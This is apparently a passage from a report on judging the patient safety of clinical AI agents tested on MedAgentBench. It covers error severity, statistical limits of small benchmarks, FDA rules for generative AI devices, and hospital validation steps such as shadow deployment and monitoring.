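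| Order that never takes effect | Nothing, since no order reaches the server | Whether the agent notices a refusal or reads the order back |

Even the first row is weaker than it looks. The patient-lookup skill includes a warning against faulty references such as "Patient/UNKNOWN", which would usually match nobody on a live server. The search would return nothing or the server would refuse the order, which can delay care but is less dangerous than a valid order in someone else's chart. An agent can make far fewer of these errors without getting any better at telling two patients apart.

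Operational reliability is also not enough for safety. An agent can file a correctly formatted potassium order for a patient whose kidneys have failed. Before it learned its skills, the same agent might have sent a malformed order that the server rejected. Reliable execution makes harmful orders as likely to take effect as good ones.

People's behaviour can change as well. Staff tend to check a tool less carefully once it is usually right, a problem known as automation bias. As a rough model,

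errors that reach patients = agent's error rate × share of errors that staff miss.

A more accurate agent can still let more wrong orders reach patients if staff check its work less carefully. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent gets 10% of orders wrong and nurses, who do not trust it, catch 95% of the errors. Then 5 wrong orders per 1,000 reach patients. If a better agent gets only 2% wrong but the nurses have relaxed and catch 70% of the errors, 6 per 1,000 reach patients. If the nurses stayed alert, the better agent would reduce harm. The benchmark does not include staff, so it cannot show which will happen.

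### Two agents with the same success rate

A success rate counts every failure equally, so answering "5.4%" instead of 5.4 lowers an agent's score as much as ordering the wrong drug.

Two agents with the same success rate can pose different risks to patients. Suppose each agent attempts 10,000 tasks and succeeds at 98% of them. Both fail 200 tasks, but in different ways. Like the agents, the chances of injury in this table are made up.

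| Kind of failure | Chance of injury per failure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent sign in the answer | 0 | 190 | 40 |
| Follow-up test not ordered | 1 in 500 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong drug or wrong patient | 1 in 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Total failures | | 200 | 200 |

Expected harm is the number of failures of each kind multiplied by the chance that one causes an injury, summed over all kinds. This is 10/500 = 0.02 injuries for Agent A and 100/500 + 60/20 = 3.2 injuries for Agent B, 160 times as many. If pharmacists caught nine in ten of B's wrong-drug and wrong-patient errors, B would still cause about 0.5 injuries, 25 times as many as A.

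A hospital would be much better off with an agent that succeeded 90% of the time and failed only on percent signs than with Agent B. An agent can also become more harmful as its score rises. One that stopped making 350 formatting mistakes but started ordering the wrong drug 50 times would score three percentage points higher.

A short test would probably miss the difference between agents A and B. Agent B orders the wrong drug or picks the wrong patient in 0.6% of tasks, so it has a 68% chance of making neither error in 64 tasks. Even on a benchmark of 300 tasks, the chance is 16%. Benchmarks are worst at detecting rare errors, and the most dangerous errors may well be rare in a system that works most of the time.

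Researchers could easily fix part of this by publishing the failures along with the score. In an afternoon, a clinician could sort by severity the 34 failures from Chen and colleagues' test of the new v2 tasks. This would answer Black's question about what type of errors agents make, at least on the benchmark.

### How much 64 attempts can rule out

GRASP's test set on MedAgentBench has 64 tasks, and its best-known agent failed about seven of them on average. Even if a future agent passed all 64, its true failure rate could be as high as about 4.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the attempts are independent, an agent with failure rate *p* passes all 64 with probability (1 − *p*)⁶⁴, which is 5% when *p* is about 4.6%.

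Under the rule of three, after *n* attempts with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 64 attempts, the limit is 4.7%. A perfect score on all 300 tasks of MedAgentBench would lower it to 1%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

The attempts are not fully independent, however. The 64 tasks come from eight templates, with eight patients each, and an agent that handles one patient correctly will often handle the other seven correctly for the same reason. Failures bunch together too. A standard correction for such groups is

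effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of attempts per template and ρ measures how strongly results within a template go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For a perfect score on 64 tasks, with *m* = 8, this gives:

| ρ | Effective number of attempts | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 4.6% |
| 0.1 | 38 | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 19% |
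| 1 | 8 | 31% |

The right value of ρ is unknown, and the correction matters only if the hospital also wants to use the agent for task types that weren't tested. If it restricted the agent to the eight tested types, in the same proportions and with similar patients, the limit would be close to 4.6%. This is a good reason to start with a short list of permitted tasks. Eight templates provide very little information about general work on a ward, and testing them on more patients would not help much.

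### The 95% threshold

Chen and colleagues write that "agents must operate with greater than 95% accuracy to ensure patient safety", but they cite no source for the number. In context, they are warning that the 91% their agent had reached without memory was not good enough, and they also call for human review of consequential actions. A threshold of 95% is a sensible round minimum for starting a supervised pilot, but it is far too low to ensure safety for many tasks.

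At 95% accuracy, an agent that handled 2,000 tasks a day would fail 100 of them. If a patient's stay involved 20 tasks and errors were independent, the agent's chance of getting all of them right would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 98% accuracy, that chance would be 67%.

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the task. A rate of 5% might be tolerable for finding a result that a doctor will check anyway, but it would be alarming for opioid doses. It also depends on how often clinicians make the same mistakes. If nurses missed 10% of follow-up tests, an agent that missed 5% would be an improvement, but Chen and colleagues do not report a human score on their tasks.

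The agent scored 98% on the original tasks with memory, which is above the threshold, and 88.67% on the new tasks, which is below it. The new tasks better represent unfamiliar work. Even if all 300 of them were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's score on them would be about 85% to 92%.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that an agent with a success rate one point lower might be the better choice if it is much cheaper and faster, even though people would have slightly more errors to catch. That could be a good trade if the extra errors are in formatting, such as the use of a percent sign, but if they are wrong drugs, a one-point drop means 100 more of them in every 10,000 tasks.

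### What the FDA requires

In the United States, an agent needs approval only if it counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from that definition. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) lists the four conditions for exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. It must work with medical information, make recommendations to health professionals, and let them independently review the basis for each recommendation.

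The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of these conditions on January 6, 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports. The agency is now also more lenient toward some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

An agent that drafted a potassium order for a doctor to approve, and displayed the laboratory result and the dosing rule, might meet all four conditions. An agent that filed the order itself probably would not, because it would be acting instead of recommending. Chen and colleagues advise presenting medication orders as recommendations and leaving the final decision to physicians. This would be safer and might also keep an agent outside device regulation. However, a hospital could then use the agent without the FDA ever having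 reviewed evidence of its safety.

The FDA has no special rules yet for agents that do count as devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. The agency states that the paper is not draft or final guidance and does not propose policy changes. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the discussion paper also does not settle which generative AI functions are devices.

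Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the FDA would rate the risk of a function by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output are. Finding a record number and ordering potassium would then require different amounts of evidence, although MedAgentBench's success rate gives them equal weight.

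The FDA is also considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks and then go through "clinical confirmation" under more realistic conditions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the proposal in detail, though Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance and has an interest in lighter requirements before launch. The article lists ten proposed areas for benchmarks. One covers whether agents recognize tool errors and stop for human approval before irreversible actions, neither of which the original MedAgentBench tests.

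According to Innolitics, the FDA would evaluate the final product as configured for use, not just the underlying model. For an agent with learned skills, that would presumably include the skill library, so a company that let its agent keep learning after clearance would change the product with every accepted edit to the library.

In June 2026, UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared what the company calls the first software device with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Innolitics says the language model talks to the patient while a fixed protocol determines the treatment. This design limits the harm a wrong output from the model can do.

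### Evidence that would support a safety claim

Moll and colleagues say that using their method in a clinic would require clinician review of each skill, a prospective comparison with current practice, and monitoring of live use. They did none of these, since their study was about the learning method. A hospital would also want to test the agent on its own system before letting it affect patient care.

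Reviewing the skills is the step that takes the least work. A typical GRASP library is short enough for a physician and a pharmacist to read in an hour or two. They would need to look up the drug codes and other facts, and to look for omissions, such as a missing kidney function check before giving potassium. They cannot tell from the skills alone how the agent will behave, because models do not always follow their skills.

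Next, the hospital could validate the agent on a copy of its own record system, with its own codes, forms and alerts. The test tasks should come from real clinician requests, including vague ones, and the test server should carry out the orders so that testers can see whether the agent fails or recovers. Clinicians would then sort the failures by severity. If the agent learned its skills elsewhere, the hospital should test it with and without them, because skills that helped on MedAgentBench could be useless or harmful in the hospital's system.

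In silent running, also called shadow deployment, the agent receives live requests, but its proposed orders are logged instead of entered in the chart. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), which covers models that grade other models' output, recommends this as an intermediate step before a tool can affect care. Silent running also solves much of the sample-size problem. A hospital with 500 suitable orders a day would collect 3,000 in six days. If none contained a serious error, the hospital could rule out a serious-error rate much above 1 in 1,000 for that mix of orders, provided that errors do not cluster.

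Silent running has two limits. First, the agent's order will sometimes differ from the doctor's when both are reasonable, so clinicians have to judge the disagreements, preferably without knowing which order came from the agent. Second, because staff don't see the agent's output, the test cannot measure whether they would rely on it too much.

Only a prospective comparison can show that an agent reduces harm. A hospital could randomly assign some wards to use the agent, then count wrong-patient orders, duplicates, delayed treatments and injuries in the wards with and without it. If 5 in 1,000 orders now contain a serious error and the agent halved that rate, the trial would need about 9,400 orders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more in practice because orders from the same ward resemble one another. Injuries are rarer than errors, so a trial that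 counted only injuries would have to be even larger.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device's launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards, and its discussion paper does not assume that every device needs a prospective study. Innolitics supports the trade because a study before launch tests one version at one time, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is a fair point about software that changes often. But monitoring finds errors after they have reached patients, so the trade is better suited to an agent that drafts vaccine orders than to one that starts opioids. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar trades before and has been reluctant to make them.

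A hospital would need to keep monitoring the agent even after a successful trial. The model's developer may update it or the laboratory may change a code, and a skill that once worked may fail. The hospital can rerun a fixed set of tests after every change and have clinicians review a random sample of the agent's orders each week. It should also freeze the skill library between reviews and treat each edit as a new version. GRASP's version records would make a harmful edit easy to undo, but only after someone had noticed the harm.
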